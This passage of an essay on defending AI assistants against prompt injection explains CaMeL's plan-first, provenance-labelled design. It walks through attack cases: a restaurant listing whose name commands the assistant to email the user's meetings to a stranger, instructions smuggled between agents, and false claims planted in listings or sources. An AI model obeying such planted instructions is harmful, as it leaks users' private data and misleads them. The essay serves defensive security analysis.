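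### Fixing the plan before reading anything

A more thorough approach is to plan the assistant's actions before it reads any outside content. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

It builds on a design that Willison proposed two years earlier, which uses two language models. A quarantined model reads outside content but has no tools, and a privileged model can use tools but never sees that content. Debenedetti and colleagues found a weakness in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an instruction planted in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant would then follow the original plan but send the document to the attacker.

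CaMeL deals with this by keeping track of where every piece of data came from:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out every step.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step requires someone to understand outside text, the program passes the text to the quarantined model and specifies what kind of answer it must return, such as an email address.
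4. The interpreter attaches labels to each value, recording its source and who may see it. Anything derived from that value carries the labels too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

In the example with Bob, the address came from the notes, so it is labeled untrusted. The policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient, so the interpreter asks the user before sending the document.

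### A restaurant question under CaMeL

Suppose a user asks for a good Italian restaurant nearby, and one fraudulent listing has a name that contains a command to email the user's meetings to a stranger. The privileged model receives only the question. It writes a program that searches Maps for Italian restaurants near the user, has the quarantined model choose the best one, and displays the choice.

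The search returns the listings, and the quarantined model reads the command in the restaurant's name. Even if it follows the command, it can only write text. It has no email tool, the program has no step for sending email, and the model's output can't add one. The meetings were also never in its context. This protection works even if nobody recognises the command, so rewording it doesn't help the attacker.

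Now suppose the user also wants the choice sent to a friend, Sam, and gives Sam's address. The program has an email step this time, but the user supplies the recipient, so the command can't redirect the message. It can still influence the message's content, and Sam might receive an email recommending a restaurant that doesn't exist. A stricter policy could require the user to approve any email that contains text from a listing.

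The attacker can also still change which restaurant the assistant recommends. The user has asked for a choice among listings, so the listings have to affect the quarantined model's answer. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the general limit, which is that an attacker who can't change the plan can still influence the data that passes through it. The security policies can stop that data from reaching the wrong tool, but they can't determine which restaurant is good.

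Tallam and Miller make the related criticism that CaMeL doesn't inspect the answer shown to the user. An answer could contain a false phone number for bookings, which the user might call. They suggest checking each answer for suspicious addresses and instructions before displaying it. That would bring back a filter that can miss things, but it seems worthwhile as a supplement to the fixed rules.

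Plans with branches give the attacker slightly more control. Suppose the user asks the assistant to book a table if the listing shows one free, and otherwise to message Sam. A false listing can determine which of these the assistant does, but it can't make the assistant do anything outside the plan.

If the user follows up with "book that one", the privileged model has to write a new program, and the fraudulent name must stay out of its context. In Willison's original design, the privileged model refers to such text by a label, without reading it. Feeding the whole conversation back to the privileged model would remove the protection.

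### What CaMeL achieves and costs

Debenedetti and colleagues claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the test environment with the imitation travel service, but acknowledge that prompt injection as a whole isn't solved. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. Their figure deserves some caution because it is second-hand and their reference for it lists a different paper. Working out how much CaMeL reduces task completion would also require the completion rate for the same models without a defense.

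Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models using AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which an orchestrator delegates work to four specialised agents. Running CaMeL in every agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. More capable models seem to cope better with writing a plan in advance, so the reduction may continue to shrink.

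Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs an exact description of the format. This is easy to supply for Maps, which returns documented fields, but much harder for an arbitrary web page. Using two models also adds delay. Tallam and Miller estimate that reading ten emails could take over ten seconds, though they base this on GPT-4's response times. The delay could be shorter for restaurants, since one call could cover several.

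To measure security, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

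The few attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent all exploited the same gap. One agent handles outside text safely as data, then includes it in a request to a second agent. The second agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the planted instruction and bases its plan on it. The researchers' extension sends instructions and outside data between agents separately, and the interpreter prevents them from being mixed. This lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

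The gap matters for Gemini because the assistant also uses an orchestrator and agents. If Google used CaMeL only inside each agent, a restaurant's name could pass from the Maps agent through the orchestrator into a request to the calendar agent, which could then follow the name as an instruction.

The zeros in the table are limited evidence for CaMeL because GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without it. The researchers attribute this partly to the benchmark's attacks, which don't adapt to the model. CaMeL's design is stronger evidence, since an attacker can't add a tool call to the plan by rewording the attack.

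A simplified version of CaMeL may not work nearly as well. *INFUSE* (2026) tested one on agents that run commands on a computer. This version kept CaMeL's principle of deriving permissions only from the user's request, but applied it as a gate on commands, without the interpreter or the quarantined model. The gate barely changed the attack success rate. The researchers say this conclusion applies only to their own adaptation.

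Related designs, which Willison (2025) discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, similarly gain safety by preventing an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. They come from a paper by researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. These designs suit a restaurant search, which doesn't need an agent that can do anything. They would not suit an assistant that has to read a restaurant's website and follow its booking instructions, because the website's text is supposed to determine the next step.

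### When the recommendation is false

None of these designs protects the recommendation itself. Three other measures can help, and the best one depends on whether the attacker planted a command or a false claim.

The most effective measure against a command in a restaurant's name is probably to keep the name away from the model. The application can assign each place a number and send the model only that number and structured fields: category, distance, price, rating and opening hours. The model picks a number, and ordinary software looks up the name and displays it. Developers can already do this with the Places API.

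This works only if the fields contain no free text from strangers. Labelling such text isn't enough. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models can mistake an attacker's text for trusted information, such as a sender's name. These attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that held the success rate of planted commands to 0.7% or less.

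Structured fields also limit what the assistant can answer. It could find a cheap pizzeria open at ten, but it could not say whether a restaurant is quiet enough for a meeting unless Maps had a field for noise. An attacker who buys five-star reviews can still corrupt the rating. Restricting the assistant to structured fields barely helps with video, because a summary has to be based on the video's content.

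Checking several sources is a better defence against false claims, provided the sources are independent. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of falsifying what any one source says about a restaurant. His chance of falsifying three independent sources is 0.1%, but if he wrote all three himself, it is still 10%. The scammers who posted false customer-service numbers used several sites, so an assistant could have found sources that agreed only because the same people wrote them.

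An assistant would therefore need sources that one person can't easily control, such as a public register of food businesses alongside the map. Checking them takes longer and puts honest restaurants that have just opened at a disadvantage. Each extra page could also contain a planted instruction, so checking more sources is safest in a design like CaMeL, where reading another page can't add an action to the plan.

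Showing sources has the smallest downside but relies the most on the user. A user might spot a command in the list of sources that Google's Maps grounding service requires. But the source for a fraudulent restaurant is its own listing, which will match whatever the assistant said. Sources are more useful for video, where an assistant could link each claim in a summary to the moment that supports it. The user could then check whether anyone actually says it, though most people who ask for a summary probably won't.

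### Platform owners and outside readers

Google runs Maps, YouTube and Gemini, so it has options that other companies lack. It can see which account wrote a restaurant's name, when that account opened and what else it has posted. It could pass this to Gemini as a label on each field, or withhold names written by new accounts until someone has checked them. It can compare a video's captions with its audio. If it finds a planted instruction, it can remove the listing or transcript, which protects other companies' assistants as well as Gemini.

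A company that only reads Google's data gets the text and perhaps a rating. It can't remove a listing or investigate its author, and if Google supplies a summary, it can't tell which words came from strangers. So it has to protect itself mainly by requesting fewer fields, keeping listings away from private data and giving the assistant fewer tools. It can also compare Google's data with another company's, which may catch something Google missed.

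Google could help these companies by marking which parts of each record the public wrote. A machine-readable label would be more useful than a warning addressed to the model, because a system like CaMeL could base its security policy on the label.

A company that owns both the platform and the assistant can act against these attacks, but it still has to see them as its problem. With Ask Studio, Google controlled the comments, the assistant and the page where the answer appeared, yet according to javoriuski it declined to treat the attack as a security bug.
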